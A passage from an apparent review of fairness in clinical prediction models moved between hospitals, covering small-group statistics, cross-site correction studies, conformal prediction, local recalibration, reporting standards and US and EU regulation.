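Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Suppose a model leaves 80% of all patients unflagged. If it flags a group of 13 at the same rate as everyone else, there is still about a 5.5% chance that it flags no one in the group. Even that result, the most extreme possible, would not be significant at the usual 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) maps this "no-power" zone for different flagging rates and uses a Bayesian test for small groups.

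*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes simulations that planted the same gap in groups of different sizes. The test detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved. If an evaluator suspects harm in such a group, it suggests examining how the model works instead, including which inputs it uses and how they relate to group membership. At the district hospital, that could mean checking whether the model relies on a respiratory rate that nurses seldom record for that group.

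### The largest gap among many groups

Evaluators often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. This number is biased upward, because the extremes are partly the groups with the best and worst luck. Suppose a model's sensitivity is exactly 80% in every group. The average gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities would be about:

| Number of groups | 40 cases in each group | 490 cases in each group |
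|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 15 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 6 points |

Even if the model served all ten groups equally well at both sites, the largest measured gap between groups would be about 6 points at the network, with 490 cases per group, and 19 at the district hospital, with 40. An evaluator can account for this difference in sample size by drawing random samples of 40 cases per group from the network's data and comparing the district hospital with those.

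A hierarchical model reduces the problem by estimating all the groups together and pulling each result towards the overall average. The less data a group has, the stronger the pull. In a simple version,

estimate = average + *k* × (group's result − average)

*k* = variance of true sensitivity between groups / (that variance + sampling variance)

Suppose true sensitivities average 80% across groups, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a group with 40 cases has a measured sensitivity of 65%, *k* is about 0.38 and the estimate is 74%. With 490 cases, *k* would be about 0.88 and the estimate 67%.

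Hierarchical estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide serious harm to a small group whose disease looks different from other patients', because the hierarchical model would treat part of that group's low sensitivity as chance variation. The evaluator also has to estimate how much true sensitivity varies between groups, which is difficult with only three or four. Results from other hospitals could help if their groups are comparable. It is safest to report the raw result, its margin of error and the number of cases alongside the hierarchical estimate.

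### Testing the audit itself

Evaluators at real hospitals rarely know the true disparity, so they can't easily tell whether an audit would have found it. The *KAISEN* paper of July 2026 tested an audit on simulated patients, for whom the researchers knew the true disparity. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and repeated this with three random cohorts, making 48 runs. The audit compared patients by 15 characteristics, such as income, insurance and sex. In some runs, the researchers distorted inputs for disadvantaged patients so that the model would misjudge them. In others, they gave about 40% of uninsured patients the wrong outcome.

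The audit mainly measured the largest gap between any two groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate. To test whether a gap was significant, the software shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a gap at least as large. For each characteristic, the researchers calculated the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting, based on the number of cases in the smallest group.

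| Characteristic | Average gap, in points | Cases in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap, in points | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security but was statistically significant less often, because the smallest racial group had so few cases. The audit could have missed a 30-point gap between age groups, so the age result doesn't show that the model treated them equally. The largest gaps were between groups defined by a combination of characteristics. The gap for race and insurance together was 70 points, but the smallest combined group had about three cases, and the researchers had not planned a significance test for this comparison.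 Much of that gap could be upward bias from picking the extremes among 14 small groups.

The "smallest detectable gap" is only a rough guide. Seven characteristics had significant gaps for all 16 diseases even though their average gaps were below that threshold. One likely reason is that the significance tests pooled the three random cohorts.

The audit's diagnostic changes certain inputs and measures how much the predictions move. It was always right about disparities with a single cause, but in those tests the researchers had specified which inputs were distorted. When they specified unrelated inputs instead, the diagnostic never identified the model as the cause in 48 runs. It found no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to wrong outcomes in the other 12, with no sign of an error.

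A third part of the system monitored the gap between insurance groups over time, in batches of 1,200 patients. At the middle of three alarm settings, it detected 40 of 48 planted increases, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three random cohorts. Seven of the eight missed increases were in another cohort. The system set its alarm level from the early data in each run, so a cohort with noisy early data got a level too high to detect a real change. A level chosen in the network could therefore work badly at the district hospital, which might also need months to see 1,200 patients.

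These results come from simulated patients, so they can't show how large disparities are in real hospitals. They do show that an audit can find no disparity for three reasons: none exists, the evaluator examined the wrong inputs, or the groups were too small. The audit's output looks the same in each case. The researchers therefore recommend reporting which inputs the evaluator examined, the number of cases in the smallest group and the smallest detectable gap. For a district hospital with 40 cases in each group and a sensitivity of about 80%, the smallest detectable gap would be 25 percentage points.

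## Does a correction made at one site hold at another?

A correction made at one site often does not hold at another. In one experiment, a correction that almost removed the gap in accuracy between age groups in a hospital's general intensive care units widened the gap in the same hospital's cardiac units. Some corrected X-ray models stayed fair on patients from other hospitals and countries, but a small gap at the original site did not reliably predict which ones would.

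### Adjusting the model's output

Schrouff and colleagues' Boston model predicts intensive care stays of more than three days. Without retraining it, they adjusted its predictions until sensitivity and false positive rate were almost exactly equal in every age group. They fitted this correction to patients in the general units, then applied it to patients in the cardiac units.

In the general units, the largest gap in accuracy between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it rose from about 7 points to 11.4, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The team also tried an adjustment for demographic parity, which aims to make the model flag the same share of every age group. This almost eliminated the gap in the shares flagged in the general units, but left a gap of about 8 points in the cardiac units, slightly more than before.

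An adjustment like this compensates for a particular mix of patients. The model in the severity example catches 50% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones. Suppose 80% of group B's cases at the source are mild, compared with half of the comparison group's. The developer closes the resulting gap in detection rates by lowering group B's threshold until the model catches 65% of that group's mild cases. At the target, half of the cases in each group are mild.

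| Sensitivity | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 70% | 70% |
| Group B, before the correction | 58% | 70% |
| Group B, after the correction | 70% | 77.5% |

The corrected model has a 7.5-point gap in sensitivity at the target site, where the original would have had none. Group B's higher sensitivity may be welcome, but it probably comes with more false alarms.

Schrouff and colleagues conclude that a correction made at the source site is guaranteed to hold at the other site mainly when the two differ only in how many patients belong to each group. But the cardiac patients at the two sites also differed in their past illnesses and treatments. Another remedy is to use only inputs that satisfy the conditions for a stable gap, but no input in this model did.

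### Correcting X-ray models during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They trained each model to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with nothing wrong. Some models had ordinary training, and others used one of five methods for making models fairer or more robust. These methods included giving more weight to small groups and adversarial debiasing, which here penalized a model if its internal features revealed a patient's group.

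The team measured gaps in the rate of missed illness. They used the false negative rate for the three conditions and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a false positive means that an ill patient is labelled healthy.

The corrections worked well in Boston. Ordinary models for an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and some of the corrected models closed it with a similar AUROC. But among the "no finding" models, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, as the impossibility results would suggest.

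The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda in Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In detecting fluid around the lungs, models with smaller age gaps in Boston also had smaller age gaps elsewhere (correlation 0.98). In detecting a collapsed lung, models with smaller gaps between white men and Black women in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere (−0.50). Of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one, so in half of them, choosing the fairest model in Boston would have helped little or done harm.

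Choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller fairness gaps outside Boston, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. To measure what the features revealed, the team froze them and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them. They chose models using only the Boston data and compared the results across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and characteristic. The training method that penalized demographic information also did best. A plausible reason is that a model can use age or race as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the shortcut depends on how common the disease is in each group at that hospital.

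This evidence is useful but weaker than the published p-values imply. Some are below 10⁻⁹⁰, which is too small to come from 42 comparisons. They appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same results, and drawing more resamples would lower the p-values without adding any data. Only the Boston and Stanford data recorded race, so every result about race outside Boston comes from one American hospital. Eight of the 42 comparisons come from Vietnam.

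The team also chose a new threshold for each dataset, which requires local diagnoses. A hospital that kept the Boston threshold might find different gaps between groups. Removing demographic information can also be a mistake. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex is a real cause of the disease and a model should take it into account.

A model that needs no correction at the site where it was trained may need one elsewhere. An ordinary "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between the sexes there. In Boston, its false positive rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, so it wrongly cleared ill women more often than ill men.

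### Debiasing in the UK and Vietnam

The Covid-19 models trained on four UK hospital groups and one Vietnamese hospital flagged nearly all the Vietnamese patients. In that study, Yang and colleagues (a different team) tried two ways to make a neural network's error rates more equal across the hospitals. One was adversarial debiasing, this time penalizing the network if its output revealed the patient's hospital. The other was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct answer and penalizes it for each wrong one. The team set the rewards to discourage differences between hospitals. They also tried leaving out respiratory rate, one of the two inputs that differed most between the countries.

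The "spread" here is the standard deviation of the false positive rate across the five sites, and the UK rates again come from subtraction.

| Neural network | Spread | False positive rate, UK | False positive rate, Vietnam | Sensitivity, Vietnam | AUROC, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.246 | 23.7% | 83.0% | 97.1% | 0.723 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.227 | 22.5% | 77.3% | 93.8% | 0.757 |
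| Reinforcement learning | 0.204 | 28.3% | 76.1% | 94.2% | 0.781 |
| Without respiratory rate | 0.196 | 32.5% | 79.5% | 93.1% | 0.694 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's ranking of Vietnamese patients, but staff would hardly have noticed a difference in its alerts. Specificity in Vietnam rose from 17.0% to 23.9%, with the model correctly clearing 21 of the 88 uninfected patients instead of 15. It also missed 16 of the 276 infected patients instead of 8.

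The difference between the two countries' false positive rates fell by 11.5 points, but 4.6 of those points came from about 1,400 extra false alarms for UK patients in the test set. The share of UK infections the model caught also rose by about 2 points. Leaving out respiratory rate produced the smallest spread in the table, but about 70% of that narrowing came from extra UK false alarms, and the model became worse at ranking patients in Vietnam.

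The fairest model by this measure would not have been the most useful one in Vietnam. XGBoost had the largest spread (0.264) but also the highest Vietnamese AUROC (0.836). The earlier bell-curve estimate implies that a local threshold that caught 90% of infections would clear about 54% of uninfected patients with XGBoost and about 43% with the reinforcement learning model. Yang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold separately at each site.

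The test patients came from the same five hospitals as the training patients, so the study only shows how the corrections worked at those hospitals. The results might differ at another hospital.

### When a smaller gap is not better care

Any method that rewards equality between groups can achieve it by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which researchers call levelling down. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* argues that this may be acceptable in other fields, but in health care it means deliberately giving some patients worse predictions, which raises ethical and legal problems.

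A model can show no gap between groups because it fails in all of them. Kumar and Rose tested an equation from national guidelines that US doctors use to predict which heart failure patients will die in hospital. At the thresholds in their study, it identified none of the deaths at Stanford, so its sensitivity was zero in every ethnic group. Its accuracy was still 93% to 96% because few patients died.

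The alternative is to make results as good as possible for the worst-served group. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2022), using five prediction tasks and hospital records from Stanford, Boston and the eICU database. They trained separate models for each group, balanced the groups in the training data, selected models by their results for the worst-served group, and used algorithms that focus training on whichever group has the worst results.

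These methods rarely beat ordinary training on everyone's data. In one exception, balancing the data improved calibration for Black patients in a Stanford model of in-hospital deaths. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a badly served group may require more data about its patients, or less noisy data. For the district hospital, that could mean recording respiratory rates more often.

### Adding patients to the training data

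If a patient group is small, a developer can give its records more weight, duplicate them or generate artificial ones. Kumar and Rose tested whether the benefits of these corrections carry over to another hospital. They trained models on 43,663 heart failure admissions in Boston or 23,566 earlier admissions at Stanford, then tested them on 37,008 later Stanford admissions.

None of the methods consistently raised AUROC within ethnic groups, whichever hospital supplied the training data, and some lowered it. Weighting and duplication raised the sensitivity of one type of Boston model by up to 3 points for some groups at Stanford when the threshold was 50%. The gain disappeared when the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the training data. Some models trained at Stanford gained up to 15 points, but this also depended on the threshold and type of model.

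The simulations suggest that extra weight helps an under-represented group when the same predictor values correspond to different risks in that group and the larger one. When the risks were the same, the model could already learn them from the larger group, and the extra weight only added noise.

Artificial data may work better for images. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used AI-generated images to fill in under-represented groups and conditions, and reported fairer results on data that differed from the training set. Kumar and Rose accept that their findings may not apply to images.

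Another option is to add data from real patients at other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy at the first. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others raised accuracy for white and Black patients but almost always lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Those patients were about 5% of the hospital's total, so a test set of 400 would include only about 21 of them, and some of the drop may be due to chance.

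It was hard to predict which data would help. Data from hospitals with more patients from a group, or with patients similar to the target's, helped that group no more than other data. The benefit depended on whether the extra data brought the share of a group that the model flagged closer to the share that had the outcome. This is partly arithmetic, because if 25% of a group have the outcome and the model flags 10%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. An evaluator also needs local outcomes for each group to compare the two shares.

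Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models using isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that converts the model's risk estimates into observed risks. They used 200 patients whom they had kept out of training. These are the average changes in accuracy, in points, for the most and least helpful added hospital:

| Added data | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
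| Best hospital | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best hospital, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Worst hospital | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst hospital, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

The authors say that combining the two methods improves the worst results as well as the best ones, but their figures support this only for white patients. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst results worse, perhaps because most of the 200 patients at a typical hospital were white. The authors also used the test results to identify the best and worst hospitals, so some of the range between them is due to chance.

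### Prediction sets for patients with missing measurements

A model can express its uncertainty by giving a set of possible outcomes instead of one risk estimate. For a model that predicts death in hospital, the set may be "survives", "dies", both or neither. In conformal prediction, the developer uses data from past patients to choose a cut-off so that, say, 90% of the sets contain the true outcome. That 90% is an average across all patients, and the share may be lower among those with missing measurements.

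You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, give those patients their own cut-off:

1. Using a separate set of hospitals, they find the measurement whose recording varies most from hospital to hospital.
2. They divide patients into those with and without that measurement.
3. They choose a cut-off for each group from patients whose outcomes they know.

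The method guarantees at least 90% coverage in both groups if new patients in each group come from the same population as the past ones. It offers no guarantee at a new hospital where patients without the measurement differ from those in the past data. It also needs outcomes from past patients in both groups. If a group has fewer than nine past patients, the method puts both possible outcomes in every set for that group, so the sets are always correct but give the doctor no information.

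The researchers tested it on 106,488 patients at 82 hospitals and on 58,879 patients in six units of one Boston hospital, using three types of model on each dataset. Compared with a single cut-off, it brought the worse of the two groups closer to 90% coverage in all six tests, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. Dividing patients by predicted risk instead did better in five of the six tests.

The improvement was smaller within individual hospitals. It fell to 0.45 points for one type of model and was close to zero for another. The third type did slightly worse than with a single cut-off, though that difference could be chance. One reason is that pooling lets errors cancel. If the target is 90%, for example, coverage of 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size meets the target when pooled.

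The sets could also miss most deaths. With one type of model, 89.5% of all sets contained the true outcome, but only 16.1% of the sets for patients who died included death. Setting cut-offs by both risk and outcome raised the second figure to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then included both survival and death.

You et al. warn that good coverage for patients with a missing measurement does not show that a method is fair across demographic groups, and does not justify withholding the measurement. Suppose two-thirds of the patients without a respiratory rate are younger and one-third are older. If coverage is 95% for the younger patients and 80% for the older ones, the average is 90%, so the method would meet a 90% target overall while falling well short of it for older patients.

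### Recalibrating or changing the threshold locally

A hospital that can't retrain a model can still recalibrate the model's risk estimates to match local outcomes, or keep the estimates and choose a different threshold.

For a simple alert, correcting the risk estimates and lowering the threshold can have the same effect. In an earlier example, the model halved its risk estimates for older patients at the district hospital, and its sensitivity for them fell from 60% to 40%. Doubling those estimates or lowering the threshold for older patients from 20% to 10% would flag exactly the same people, so either change would restore sensitivity to 60%.

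Recalibration is better than setting separate thresholds if doctors read the risk estimates themselves, or if the hospital wants a 20% threshold to mean the same risk for everyone. But even perfectly calibrated estimates can leave a gap in sensitivity between groups, and closing it would require separate thresholds.

The data they need depend on the aim:

| Local change | Data needed |
|---|---|
| A threshold that flags a fixed number of patients | The model's scores for local patients |
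| A threshold that catches a chosen share of each group's cases | Scores and outcomes for enough cases in each group |
| Raising or lowering everyone's odds by the same factor | Scores and the overall outcome rate |
| Recalibrating each group separately | Scores and outcomes for patients at all levels of risk in each group |

The first change is the easiest because a hospital with 50 isolation beds can flag the 50 patients with the highest scores without knowing anyone's outcome. It would still need outcomes to check whether the alerts were fair because, as *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out, a good AUROC does not show that error rates are equal across groups at the chosen threshold. The second change needs more cases than a small hospital may have. If the hospital uses only 40 cases from a group to set a threshold that catches 90% of them, the true share could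 easily be 9 points higher or lower.

Neither method improves the ranking of patients within a group, so neither could have fixed the Oxford model's performance in Hanoi or made up for missing respiratory rates.

Both can also go wrong if outcomes are missing. In the earlier example, unrecorded deaths at home made a sensitivity of 60% look like 86%. If the hospital were aiming for 80%, its staff would conclude that they could safely raise the threshold for older patients, and the model would then miss even more of those who die. It would be safer to set the threshold using a random sample of patients whom staff had followed up after they went home.

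## What do reporting standards and laws require, and what do studies report?

Reporting standards now call for results by patient group and the amount of missing data, which would reveal some differences in record completeness between hospitals. Most published fairness studies leave out several details readers need. US and European laws place duties on hospitals and developers, but they don't clearly require a hospital to test a model separately on each group of its own patients.

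### What the standards ask for

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that any study developing or testing a prediction model should report. Several bear directly on fairness at a new site:

- performance in key patient groups, with confidence intervals;
- the number of outcomes and the amount of missing data in each data source or setting, with any differences between demographic groups;
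- how the researchers handled missing data;
- whether data cleaning and outcome assessment were similar for every group;
- how the test data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors.

The checklist covers only what researchers report. They could drop every patient with a missing respiratory rate and still comply fully by disclosing the exclusion, even though dropping those patients can hide a disparity. Authors need to report variation between hospitals only if they examined it. Another item covers how to handle poor or unavailable inputs once a model is in use, but it applies only to studies that develop a model. Researchers who tested an existing model at the district hospital could leave that information out.

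*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging whether a study's results are believable, with 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. They cover whether the dataset was representative, whether staff assessed predictors and outcomes in a similar way for all participants, and whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately. The reader then rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. None of the questions is specifically about results by patient group, although the accompanying guidance discusses fairness. Riley and colleagues recommend an earlier version of these questions for choosing a validation dataset, and say researchers should "ideally" examine results by group.

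The reader also rates applicability, which is how well a study's patients, predictors and outcomes match the intended use. This rating matters most to the district hospital, because a study of the network's patients could have a low risk of bias and still be a poor guide to a hospital where staff record half as much.

STANDING Together, an international project on health datasets, makes the most detailed requests about missing data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents its 29 recommendations, 18 for people who compile datasets and 11 for people who use them. The project asks compilers to report how much data is missing and why, particularly if this differs between groups. It also asks them to describe any groups left out, any measurements that are less accurate for some groups, and any outcomes at high risk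 of bias, such as health-care cost used as a proxy for need. It asks users to decide in advance which groups might be at risk, report performance for each with its uncertainty, and then look for performance gaps in other groups.

The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator adopts them. They are easier to apply outside rich countries than a fixed list of groups would be, because users following them choose groups that matter locally, such as castes or tribes. The project recruited advisers from low-income and middle-income countries. By contrast, only one of the 200 people who answered the second survey for TRIPOD+AI was in Africa.

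### Which gaps in the records would show up?

Suppose researchers test the emergency model at both invented hospitals and follow all this guidance.

| Difference at the district hospital | Most relevant item | Would it reveal the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses leave more respiratory rates blank | Missing data in each setting | Yes |
| They leave more blank for older patients | Missing data by group | Yes |
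| Software replaces blanks with a normal value | Data cleaning | Only if the researchers know about it |
| Nurses enter 18 breaths a minute without counting | Differences in measurement | Only if someone suspects it |
| Older patients die at home without the hospital learning of it | Outcome assessment | Only if someone suspects it |
| Some patients can't afford to come to hospital | Groups left out | Only if someone suspects it |

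A breakdown of missing data by group is essential. If nurses record a respiratory rate for 85% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, and the groups are the same size, the hospital would report that 32.5% of patients had no recorded rate. From that figure alone, a reader would know that records were incomplete but not that most of the gaps were in older patients' records.

Unrecorded deaths are harder to find because they leave no blank in the dataset, so the researchers would correctly report that no outcome data were missing. They could also say they assessed the outcome the same way for every group, by checking the hospital's records.

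In one item, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to compare the distribution of important predictors in the development and test data. This comparison could mislead readers when records are incomplete because, as in the earlier breathing example, they could mistake missing respiratory rates for a sign that patients are healthier.

A study that tests an existing model at a new site reports how much data is missing there, but readers may have to look for the source system's figure in a development paper from years earlier, and it may not have been reported at all.

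### What 87 publications reported

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) searched six databases for work on bias in diagnostic and clinical prediction models from January 2019 to August 2026. The review included 87 publications and scored each on a list of ten items, with one point for each item reported. A second assessor checked the scores.

| Item | Share that reported it |
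|---|---|
| Which patient characteristics the authors examined | 100% |
| Number of patients in every group | 83% |
| A formal definition of the fairness measure | 63% |
| That no patient's data were in both training and test sets | 47% |
| Uncertainty in each group's results | 44% |
| The decision threshold and how the authors chose it | 36% |
| Where the group labels came from and how many were missing | 30% |
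| The effect of a fairness correction and its cost in accuracy | 25% |
| Results for combinations of characteristics, such as age and sex | 22% |
| A plan to monitor fairness over time or after deployment | 8% |

The average score was 4.6 out of 10. Five publications scored at least 8, and none scored 10.

If a publication omits the threshold, another hospital can't check a reported gap in sensitivity, and if it omits the uncertainty, the hospital can't tell whether the gap is due to chance. The figure for monitoring may overstate how often models are monitored, since a publication earned the point for describing a plan, whether or not anyone had carried it out.

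The average is a rough guide to the state of reporting because the choice of papers lowers it in some ways and raises it in others. The 87 publications include some reviews and methods papers that had no model to monitor or data to split, which lowers the scores. But Alluhaibi excluded 92 papers at the last stage because they gave no results by patient group. Counting those papers would reduce the share that reported uncertainty for each group from 44% to 21%.

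A reporting score measures how fully a study is described, not whether it is right. A badly designed study described in full can score higher than a careful one that omits details. In a separate appraisal of methods, Alluhaibi had moderate or high concerns about 63 of the 87 publications, although only one person made those judgements. The reporting score also gives every item equal weight, so defining a measure counts as much as planning to monitor patients.

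A more basic limitation for a move between health systems is that the list has no item for missing predictors, unrecorded outcomes or testing at another site. Its item on missing labels covers only patients' characteristics, such as ethnicity. The network could therefore publish a study that scored 10 out of 10 without reporting anything about how the model would work at the district hospital.

Better reporting would not necessarily make results comparable either. Alluhaibi examined five studies with clearly defined measures of disparity and found the measures too different to combine. Most of the numerical evidence came from medical images, especially chest X-rays and photographs of skin, with less on models that use hospital records and on countries other than the United States. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for that checklist, which should make it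 easier to compare reporting between fields.

### Laws and official guidance

| Rule or guidance | Who must act | Must anyone test the model locally? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on discrimination through decision support tools | Hospitals and other providers that receive federal money | Not explicitly |
| US transparency rule for certified health records | Companies that supply the software | No, they must provide documentation |
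| EU AI Act | Mainly developers, with some duties for hospitals | No explicit test by patient group |
| World Health Organization guidance | Nobody, because it is advisory | It recommends testing on data that represent the intended setting |

The US discrimination rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers any provider that receives Medicare payments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). That includes nearly every US hospital. These providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, notes that the definition includes tools that aren't automated, such as a paper scoring chart, but excludes scheduling software.

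The US health department, HHS, describes the duty to identify these risks as ongoing but doesn't prescribe the steps or, according to McDermott, specify how often a hospital must assess a tool. A hospital might therefore argue that reading the developer's fairness report was a reasonable effort.

The rule is still largely in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts that extended the definition of sex discrimination to cover gender identity, but it left the section on decision support tools in place. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the remaining provisions still apply.

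The invented emergency model uses age, so a US hospital would have to consider whether it discriminates. If the model used only vital signs and blood results, the hospital would have no specific duty to identify it, even if the model missed more older patients because respiratory rates were not recorded. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply. Income is not on the rule's list, so a gap between richer and poorer patients could fall outside the rule.

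The transparency rule has applied since January 2025 to companies that supply certified electronic record software. If they supply a predictive model, they must let users see how the developer addressed fairness and whether anyone tested the model on outside data. The company can mark some results, including performance on local data, as unavailable. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider reduction in certification rules. Without them, a hospital would have to get the information through its contract with the supplier.

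In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, also issued guidance for developers on managing AI devices throughout their use. Alluhaibi notes that the guidance is still a non-binding draft.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the use of a model in a new health system. Under Article 10, as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems must use data that take account of the geographical and clinical setting where they intend the system to work, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who trained a model in Sweden and sold it in Romania might therefore have to show that the data suited Romanian hospitals, but could do so without testing the model at each hospital that bought it.

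Hospitals have a smaller role under the Act. If they control the data that go into a high-risk system, they must make sure those data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that failed to record half of its older patients' respiratory rates could have trouble meeting this requirement, though courts have not yet interpreted it.

None of these duties applies yet. Alluhaibi explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 sets two start dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

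### Countries that import models

American and European rules give little protection to patients elsewhere. The AI Act covers systems that developers sell in the EU or whose output people use there. If a European company sold a model only to hospitals in Vietnam, the Act would not require the company to show that its data suited Vietnamese patients.

Importing countries can set their own conditions. In India, the national medical research council's 2023 ethical guidelines call for clinical and field validation of health AI before it is used on patients. That is closer to a local test than anything in the US rules, but the guidelines are not a statute, and a validation study could satisfy them with too few patients to compare castes or income groups. The World Health Organization's 2023 advice to regulators recommends outside testing on data that represent the intended population and setting.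 Hospitals and developers would have to follow this advice only if a government wrote it into law.

A hospital can also use the reporting standards when it buys a model. Moons and colleagues suggest that health professionals check whether a model is applicable before buying it. The district hospital could ask the developer for the decision threshold, the number of cases in each age group, and the share of patients in each group who were missing each input. It could then compare those shares with a sample of its own charts to check whether the model depends on measurements its nurses rarely have time to take.
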